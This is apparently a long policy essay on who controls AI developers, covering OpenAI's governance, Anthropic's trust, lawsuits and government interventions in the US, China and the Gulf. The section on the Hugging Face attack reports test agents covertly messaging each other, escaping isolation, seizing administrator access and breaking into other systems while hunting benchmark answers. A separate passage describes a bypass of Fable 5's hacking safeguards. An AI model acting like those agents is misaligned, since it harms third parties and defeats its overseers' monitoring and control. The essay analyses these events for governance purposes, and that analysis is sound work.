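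The argument is that an AI start-up needs skilled researchers and huge amounts of computing power but has too little cash to pay for them, so it pays partly in shares. The shares make employees and suppliers want the company to take profitable risks, as an investor would. Unlike an ordinary investor, however, employees can stop the company working by leaving, and suppliers can do so by withholding their computers.

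Shares can change whether employees benefit from a risky release. Suppose a release has a 40% chance of tripling a company's value and a 60% chance of ruining it. An employee with $2 million in shares would have $6 million if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. On average, the employee would have $2.4 million, a gain of $400,000. A colleague who receives only a salary would gain nothing from success and have a 60% chance of losing their job. That risk matters little to AI researchers, because other companies are eager to hire them.

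Altman's dismissal put much of the gain on OpenAI employees' unsold shares at risk. In February 2024, three months after the crisis, an investment firm bought shares from employees at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

The article considers several remedies:

- A company could give employees more shares if it met safety goals over, say, three years. However, safety is hard to measure, and some dangers would appear only after the shares had been paid out. The article suggests that a body like Anthropic's trust should judge the results.
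- It could raise money through bonds that it need not repay if it meets its social goals. Abandoning them would then reduce the profits available to shareholders.
- It could borrow cheaply through debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which would dilute everyone else's stake.

Either kind of debt would provide cash for salaries, so the company could hand out fewer shares. But it would need lenders willing to accept lower returns, and there may be far too few to fund a leading AI model. The article concludes that people who think AI is seriously dangerous should not rely on companies' private arrangements.

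If this argument is right, an outsider should ask who could bring the company to a halt and how those people are paid, as well as who elects the directors.

### Whether one crisis proves the theory

The article says it "can only speculate" about why the board lost. Employees who threatened to resign may have been protecting their shares, but they may also have admired Altman, feared for the organisation or followed their colleagues, and the threat alone doesn't show which motives they had.

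The board may simply have handled the dismissal badly. The article itself suggests that directors were too far from daily work to foresee how staff and Microsoft would react. The board might have survived if it had prepared staff and Microsoft and fully explained its decision. The superstakeholder theory implies that it would still have lost, because employees' shares would have been worth just as much. No AI developer's board has repeated the attempt with better preparation, so the case doesn't show which explanation is right.

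Later events count against the broadest version of the theory, that the profit motive always overrides the charter. Kolter testified in 2026 that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance, according to the court record quoted in Not For Private Gain (2026). OpenAI also paused some training that August. Employees and suppliers with shares could have objected, but no revolt like the one in 2023 became public.

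The evidence better fits a narrower claim, that people with a share in the profits may accept a delay of a few weeks, which costs them little, but fight a decision that could destroy the company. In the model of a pledge, their resistance adds to *C*, the cost of keeping the promise, probably most when *C* is already high.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 tested whether OpenAI's controller would hear of a danger in time. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. It ran them as agents, meaning copies of a model that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. The model behind most of the attack was an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

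The table combines the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with the warning described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 12 | Left a first message for each other in a shared software store | No known response |
| Late May | Used the store to reach the internet | One team saw messages and internet access, but those who led the July response did not grasp their significance |
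| June 26–27 | Gained administrator access to the store | Received an alert, and decided that the test did not need to stop |
| July 4–8 | Overloaded the store, then found new ways to communicate and get online | Rebuilt the store and resumed testing |
| July 9–13 | Broke into an application on another cloud service, then into Hugging Face | Had no monitoring of the agents' reasoning on these tests |
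| July 13–19 | Broke into OpenAI's own research systems | Noticed unusual activity on July 19 |
| July 20–21 | Activity already under investigation | Linked it to Hugging Face, which had announced the attack on July 16, and told the public |

According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 joined the attack. They were mostly looking for answers to the test, which had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in messages during the attack. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from copying private data.

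OpenAI had left off many of the protections it gives its public models. It later found that the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could make such break-ins more than 100 times less likely. It also estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI therefore already knew how to build the missing precautions.

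This could happen without anyone overruling the Foundation, because engineers and on-call staff made the important decisions, apparently as routine technical matters. Information seems to have been a greater problem here than a difference in aims between manager and owner, the usual form of the agency problem that Jensen and Meckling described. Even the people who rebuilt the store did not understand what another team had seen in May.

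Developers without nonprofit control also failed to prevent such incidents. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) noted in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that Anthropic's agents had also broken into other companies. Not For Private Gain adds Meta, although it considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious. These three developers have very different controllers, and knowing who controlled each one would not have helped an outsider foresee which would lose control of its agents.

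### What the safety committee did

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had authority over this kind of decision. Its remit covers how the company develops and releases models. Kolter also has "full observation rights" at the business's board meetings and access to information about safety decisions, according to Fortune (2025).

It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the warnings in May and June, or whether it approved resuming testing in July. Three days after disclosing the attack, OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the company's review. But OpenAI's public summary of that review, published on August 26, does not mention the committee.

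Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee has the means to do its job. Its members are part-time directors, and the group found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone specifically to help them. The Foundation might have such staff without announcing it. If it has none, the committee must rely largely on the people it oversees to learn what is going wrong.

The independence of those people is also in dispute. In October 2026, three former employees published a letter about their dismissal from OpenAI, and the company responded with an internal memo and a public statement. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the dispute concerned safety staff who had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation. The dismissals alone do not show that OpenAI punished them for what they found, but if other staff believe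 it did, they may tell the committee less.

### California's suit against the Foundation and the company

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's business. He accuses them of unfair or deceptive business practices and of creating a public nuisance. The table compares the main allegations in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* with OpenAI's statements in its report on the attack and its reply to the suit. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

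| California's allegation | OpenAI's account |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, so the attack was foreseeable | It had tested the isolation of the agents, which got out through previously unknown flaws; the attack "should never have occurred" |
| It ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped | Some early signals should have led to a faster response |
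| It misled the public about its controls and monitoring | It monitored many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests |
| It refused to give investigators detailed information | It has worked constructively with the attorney general and will continue to |
| It puts growth ahead of safety | It takes such behaviour by models seriously, and every major AI laboratory faces the problem |

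The last two replies come from a spokesperson quoted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). In its report, OpenAI concedes much of the factual case about warnings and monitoring. A court would find it harder to decide whether OpenAI knew how great the danger was and whether its public assurances were deceptive.

The two sides' accounts also differ on how OpenAI discovered the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI's report says its own security alert led it to the agents, and that it then notified Hugging Face.

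California also says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both figures are right, the public record included no more than a third of the incidents, and a forecaster relying on it would have badly underestimated how often OpenAI's safeguards failed.

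The suit seeks court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. Counting each misled customer as a violation would produce a much larger total. For a company of OpenAI's size, the court orders could matter more than the penalties.

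Bonta named the Foundation in the suit to try to hold it responsible along with the company it controls. A ruling against the Foundation would give its directors a stronger reason to ask about tests before something goes wrong. However, the suit relies on consumer-protection and nuisance law, so it may not settle what the 2025 memorandum requires of the directors.

In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue that investigators should concentrate on managers' decisions. They think calling agents "rogue" helps the company by making the attack look like something nobody chose. The timeline partly supports this view, because people at OpenAI chose to keep the test running after the June alert. It doesn't show who above the on-call staff knew about that choice.

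### Musk's attempt to enforce OpenAI's founding promises

OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation states that its technology "will benefit the public" and that the company will seek to make technology open source "when applicable". Musk, an early funder of OpenAI who now controls a competitor, xAI, sued Altman and OpenAI in 2024, alleging that they had betrayed this mission by working with Microsoft to make money from the technology.

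Such a promise is hard to enforce because few people can sue. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains that usually only the directors or the state attorney general can enforce the duties of a nonprofit's board. Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, doesn't let donors do so. The directors would have to sue their own colleagues, so in practice the public depends on the attorney general.

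In May 2026, the jury found that Musk had brought his claims too late. It therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises, and the verdict does not mean that nobody could ever enforce them.

The ground for the verdict still shows a weakness in such promises. OpenAI moved away from its original form in stages over several years. Someone who sues after the first small step may struggle to show any harm, but may miss the deadline for suing by waiting until the change is obvious. If a promise included a date or a number, such as a duty to publish a report every year, it would be much clearer when it was broken.

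Anthropic's trust has a similar problem. According to the company's legal advisers, Anthropic itself or groups of long-standing shareholders with large enough stakes can sue to enforce the trust agreement. The *Harvard Law Review* article points out that shareholders might sue trustees who cost them money, but have little reason to sue trustees who allow a profitable but dangerous release.

Musk's case did give outsiders evidence they would not otherwise have had. Kolter's account of his committee's two requests for delay came from the trial. Details of directors' outside interests also came from it, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the Foundation's first year under the memorandum. The review reports that Altman holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and director Adam D'Angelo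 all own shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum.

These interests weaken the idea that a nonprofit's directors have no money at stake, though they do not show that any director made a bad decision about safety. In EyesOnOpenAI's *CA Attorney General Must Revisit His Deal with OpenAI* (2026), a coalition of more than 50 organisations cited the trial evidence when it asked Bonta to reopen the agreement.

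Musk also tried to buy control of OpenAI in February 2025, when he led a group that offered $97.4 billion for it. Altman rejected the offer. Because a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, Musk had no dispersed shareholders to win over, unlike the bidder in Hart and Zingales's takeover example.

### Which powers gave way

| Power | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The nonprofit board's right to dismiss the chief executive | Altman's dismissal, 2023 | Gave way in four days |
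| The nonprofit's ability to resist a takeover | Musk's bid, 2025 | Held |
| The safety committee's right to delay a model | At least two formal requests before the 2026 trial | Held, according to its chair |
| The committee's oversight of testing | Warnings before the Hugging Face attack, 2026 | No public sign that anyone used it in time |
| An early funder's attempt to enforce the founding mission | Musk's lawsuit, 2024–2026 | Failed because he sued too late |
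| The attorney general's right to sue | California's suit, 2026 | Undecided |

The powers that worked when tested were used either to block an outsider or to impose a limited delay. Using the one that clearly failed threatened the company's leadership, its staff's wealth and its supply of computing power all at once. Someone deciding how far to trust a guardian should therefore consider what the people needed to carry out a particular decision would lose by doing so.

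These cases can't show how often guardians succeed, because quiet successes rarely become public. Suppose a safety committee steps in 20 times. Managers accept 18 of its decisions without dispute, and the other two lead to public disputes that the committee loses. Newspaper readers would see only the two defeats, although the committee prevailed 90% of the time. Before Kolter testified, an outsider counting known cases would have missed both of his committee's formal requests.

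If a committee never hears about a danger and nobody suffers visible harm, the failure may also go unreported. The public learned of the Hugging Face attack partly because the victim was another company, which announced it.

### Whether to release the strongest internal models

A new dispute could test control of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios reported on November 24, 2026 that many employees at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Both companies reportedly have models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some insiders think they can solve the problem, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

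OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Neither company promised to withhold a particular model.

The employees' doubts are a problem for the superstakeholder theory, because many of them own shares whose value a delay could reduce. California's complaint also quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". But expressing a worry is much easier than resigning or giving up a large gain. "Many" employees may also be a minority, and the rest could still side with managers who want to release.

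Formal control of OpenAI gives reason to expect caution, because the Foundation's committee can halt a release. But the company released Astra quickly, which suggests that any delay would be short. OpenAI is also considering a stock market listing, which makes a long delay more expensive.

At Anthropic, the decision depends mainly on whether the founders agree, because the trust cannot directly block a single model. The company's current policy requires a delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead or its competitors have strong safeguards. If OpenAI has equally powerful models that its own staff think are unsafe, neither condition is likely to hold. A long delay would then be the founders' choice rather than something the company had promised.

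Withholding a model from customers would also leave an important risk in place. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Outsiders should therefore forecast separately whether a company will sell a model, whether its staff will use it, and how closely anyone will monitor that use. Knowing who controls the company may help with the first forecast, but the Hugging Face attack suggests that it helps much less with the other two.

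## Governments as controllers of AI developers

A government can own an AI developer, direct it or regulate it. Abu Dhabi's government owns the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre that makes the Falcon models, and can choose who runs it. The US Commerce Department directed Anthropic in June 2026 with an order that led the company to withdraw its Fable 5 model from every customer. California regulates developers through its AI safety law, SB 53, which lets each company decide when to release a model.

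Outsiders get the most warning from regulation, because anyone can read a law before companies have to obey it. Government ownership also tends to change slowly. A government may issue a direction that applies to only one company and one decision, and may never publish it.

### Channels of control in China

The Chinese government owns little or nothing of some leading developers, but it has other ways to influence them.

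| Channel | How it works | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registration | A company must register a chatbot or image generator that it offers to the public | DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Moonshot all offer public chatbots |
| State investment | Government funds buy shares, and can vote them or refuse to invest again | Funds backed by several cities have invested in Z.ai |
| Golden shares | A state fund buys about 1% of a business, often with a board seat or a veto | A state fund bought 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary in 2023 |
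| Party committees | Communist Party members in a company form a group that can press the Party's priorities on managers | Alibaba has a Party committee |
| Export rules | The commerce ministry can require a licence to transfer technology abroad | Some recommendation algorithms have needed a licence since 2020 |

The importance of these channels varies by company. Liang Wenfeng owns most of DeepSeek, and private investors, including Alibaba, back Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. The state's influence over those two therefore depends more on registration, export rules and informal pressure than on owning shares. Informal pressure leaves little public record, so outsiders cannot tell how often officials use it.

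Registration gives the Chinese state its clearest power over public AI products. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a review of 2024, compares the process to licensing. Companies registered 238 systems that year, bringing the total to 302. Each model must answer questions from a test bank about prohibited content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. The test does little to measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

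Registration also leaves gaps. It covers only services for the public, so a company can train a model and use it internally without registering. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, as they can with many Chinese models, the government cannot recall the copies.

State control is more direct at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that trains its own models and tests those of other developers. In July 2025, it and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* They also published tests of Chinese and foreign models, for which the laboratory used software from the UK's AI Security Institute.

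### China's industry commitments

Few Chinese companies signed the Seoul pledge when governments announced it in May 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the pledge's creators had approached Chinese companies beforehand, and that those that didn't sign were not necessarily uninterested. More Chinese companies had joined by the Paris summit in February 2025, according to MLex (2025).

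In December 2024, 17 companies in China, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments that an industry alliance had drawn up. The alliance is part of CAICT, a government think tank, so the state was involved even though the pledge was voluntary. The companies agreed to set up safety teams, test their models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and support safety research, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies.

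AI Frontiers judged that these commitments closely match the Seoul pledge. But AGORA's summary doesn't include danger thresholds or a commitment to pause, which are the most demanding parts of the Seoul pledge.

Evidence about whether the companies kept their commitments is weak. In July 2025, DeepSeek and other signatories disclosed how they had carried out the commitments, but these were the companies' own accounts. Concordia AI's database had more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations by the end of 2024, which shows that Chinese researchers were testing models but doesn't establish that each signatory was. AI Frontiers concluded in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul pledge had fulfilled it, but that pledge is separate from these commitments, and compliance with it was uneven in other countries too.

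DeepSeek's absence from a second round of commitments in July 2025 may mean that it was withdrawing, or that the second document was only a plan for future work that companies had no reason to sign yet.

### Whether state direction makes Chinese developers predictable

Chinese developers are predictable where the government has published a rule and enforces it. An outsider can be confident that a major public chatbot in China is registered and will refuse to discuss some political subjects, whichever company made it. A company that ignored the rules could lose its home market. In the model of a pledge, *P* is high and fairly certain, so the company's own aims hardly matter.

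Safety behaviour is much harder to forecast where no such rule exists. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had published no safety frameworks by mid-2026, so outsiders have few specific promises to compare with their conduct. The gap between DeepSeek's and Z.ai's scores in the AI Safety Index suggests that developers under the same government also behave differently.

Companies controlled by the same government might also all change their behaviour at once. Suppose three developers each have a 10% chance of abandoning a safety practice in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that all three abandon it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If they all follow the same instruction, it is 10%. A forecaster's average score for individual companies would be the same in both cases, but the chance that no company keeps the practice would be a hundred times higher in the second.

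A shared controller could equally improve safety at all its developers at once. If China's leaders required tests for dangerous abilities, all the country's developers would probably start running them. But AI Frontiers found that in 2025 safety came second to development and economic growth. The association China created that February to represent it on AI safety had no dedicated staff or budget.

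### State-linked developers in the Gulf

Two developers in Abu Dhabi, the Technology Innovation Institute and G42, signed the Seoul pledge. The institute belongs to a government research council. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of its president. G42's investors include Microsoft and the state fund Mubadala.

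G42 published its safety framework by the February 2025 deadline. The framework covers models that could help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. G42 promises to restrict a model's deployment if it cannot put the required safeguards in place, and to pause development if it cannot protect the model well enough from theft. The institute did not publish a framework by the deadline. It lets anyone download many of its Falcon models under licences that forbid harmful uses, but it cannot see how people use the copies on their own computers.

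The same government controls both developers, so an outsider could not have used that fact to predict which one would publish on time. G42's business may explain more. It wanted American chips and partners, for which it needed Washington's approval, and it agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in 2024. Publishing a framework may have helped reassure American officials. Anyone forecasting whether G42 would keep its pause commitment should therefore consider what the US government wants as well as what Abu Dhabi wants.

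### The Pentagon's demands on Anthropic

The US government has also used its powers over American developers in which it has no controlling stake. Its longest dispute is with Anthropic. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using a special version of Claude in March 2025. Anthropic's terms had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

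Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He also thought AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed.

On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

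After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency on February 27 to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with it. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on March 3. *ICYMI*, a summary from the law firm Wiley, reports that government lawyers later told the court the ban was narrower than Hegseth had announced, and that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

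Anthropic's limits were a credible commitment in this case because the company kept them when doing so became expensive. Its Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, a small part of its revenue. Losing every customer that also sold to the military would have cost far more, and Lin found that the government's actions threatened to cripple the company.

Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, who study company law, argue in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026) that Anthropic's structure helps explain the refusal. In their view, Anthropic's business exists mainly to pursue its mission, so it cannot easily justify a contract that conflicts with that mission. Since its restructuring, OpenAI has been able to present a military contract as a way to fund its nonprofit parent's charitable work. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal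 within hours of Anthropic's exclusion.

Their theory fits both companies' choices, but with only one refusal and one acceptance, we cannot separate the effect of a company's structure from the effect of the people in charge. Amodei negotiated with the Pentagon himself for months, and there is no public sign that the Long-Term Benefit Trust told him what to do.

### What the courts have decided

Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. In California, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it and had given it no proper chance to respond first. Nobody disputed that Anthropic has no way to alter or shut down a Claude model once the Pentagon has installed it. The day after the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official emailed Amodei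 about a contract and wrote that they were "very close".

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result under the other law. It declined to suspend the designation in April (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026) and upheld it by two votes to one on September 25. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026), and noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In the one such incident that Lin examined, a health agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

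The judges disagreed mainly about whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. The majority held that the risk depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by the technology trade association CCIA. Dissenting Judge Karen Henderson thought Congress had meant deliberate and deceptive sabotage. She warned that under the majority's reading, a supplier becomes a risk merely by being willing to enforce contract terms that the Pentagon considers too restrictive.

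On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant it. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

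If the ruling stands, it will raise *C*, the cost of keeping a promise to limit military use, for every developer that sells to the US government. Outsiders should then trust such promises less, especially from companies that have never had to defend them.

### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, the government intervened for more caution instead of less. On June 2, Trump signed an executive order that lets developers voluntarily give the government early access to powerful models. The order expressly disclaims any power to require a licence for an AI model, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026).

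Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later, on June 9. Amazon researchers then found a way around its safeguards against hacking. On June 12, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted sibling, Mythos 5. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

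The two sides disagree about how serious the flaw was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the bypass gave access to the model's full hacking abilities, and quoted an official who blamed Anthropic's "recklessness". A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one attack the researchers had demonstrated.

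Anthropic's evidence is more specific, but it comes from tests the company ran itself. The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concluded that the order probably rested on a 2018 export control law and was unprecedented in its breadth.

The department lifted the order on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. But Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was still unclear which changes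 had satisfied the department. Other developers therefore could not tell how to avoid a similar order.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and gave around 20 companies access on June 26 (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026).

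OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* stated that the most powerful version had not reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking in the company's own framework. An outsider who had read the framework would therefore not have expected the government to approve customers individually. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step that should not become the "long-term default". The company had a strong reason to accept it, since Anthropic's experience had just shown what a government order could do.

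Critics called the result an informal licensing system. They were concerned that, without published criteria or appeals, officials could favour some companies over others (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*).

### A controller that owns nothing

The table compares the three American interventions.

| Intervention | Tool | What the government wanted | Reasons given |
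| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pentagon and Anthropic, February–March 2026 | Ban on military use and supply | Fewer limits on how the military uses Claude | Public accusations, and a four-page memo that Anthropic saw only after suing |
| Commerce Department and Anthropic, June 2026 | Export control order | Stronger safeguards against hacking | Order not published |
| White House and OpenAI, June 2026 | Request | A slower and narrower release | Security concerns, without published criteria |

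The US government overruled Anthropic's managers in the Fable 5 case, and OpenAI accepted a government request without being ordered to. In the Pentagon dispute, the government imposed a penalty, but Anthropic kept its limits. The government's control was therefore real but temporary, and it was stronger over releases than over the terms on which a company would sell.

These interventions were also very hard to foresee. If a forecaster had read the executive order on June 2 and given a 5% chance that the government would force a leading model off the market that month, their Brier score would have been 0.90, close to the worst possible score of 1.

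Different officials also wanted different things at the same time. While the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. As with Chinese coal mines, a forecaster needs to know which part of the government will make the decision.

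### Would a nationalised developer keep its promises?

Public ownership could make some promises more credible because a government can stop several developers at once. In the earlier example of two developers, a developer that keeps its pledge loses 4 if the other does too and 8 if the other breaks its pledge, so each breaks its pledge if it expects the other to.

Suppose that the state from the earlier model takes over both developers. It can order both to keep the pledge, so the loss from keeping it is 4 at each. The state normally weighs a benefit of 7 against that loss and keeps the pledge. There is a 30% chance that its priorities change, in which case the benefit is only 2 and it breaks the pledge. The pledge therefore holds 70% of the time, whereas two private developers that distrusted each other would never keep theirs.

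This advantage disappears if a strong developer abroad carries on. If foreign competition raises the cost to 8, the state breaks its pledge because 8 exceeds 7, even though its priorities have not changed. Nationalisation would then have replaced a race between companies with one between countries. A treaty might prevent that, and governments could negotiate one more easily if they controlled their developers directly.

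A state can also wait longer than a company can, because it does not depend on investors and can keep paying for computers that generate no revenue.

The main weakness of a state's promises is that they are hard to enforce. California can sue OpenAI if the company breaks its agreement, but only a government's own courts and legislature can hold a state laboratory to a promise. American regulators have tended to go easier on public facilities than on private ones. The D.C. Circuit stressed that judges owe the executive more deference on national security, and officials would probably say that any decision about a state AI laboratory concerned national security.

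Lin's ruling shows that courts can still restrain the executive. But it came six months after Trump and Hegseth announced their bans, and because a private company had the money and a reason to sue. Managers of a state laboratory could not easily sue if they thought a minister had broken a safety promise. Outsiders might not even learn of the broken promise, because the government could classify the test results.

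On credibility alone, the case for nationalisation is strongest for a joint pause by developers in one country. It is weak for promises that outsiders have to check, such as publishing test results or reporting accidents. A law requiring every private developer to pause at the same threshold could achieve much of the same coordination and would keep the regulator separate from the companies.

Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a law would be most credible if it were slow to change and let independent inspectors see the evidence behind each decision. It would also have to limit officials' use of other powers, because otherwise a developer that had met every published requirement could still receive an unpublished order, as Anthropic did.
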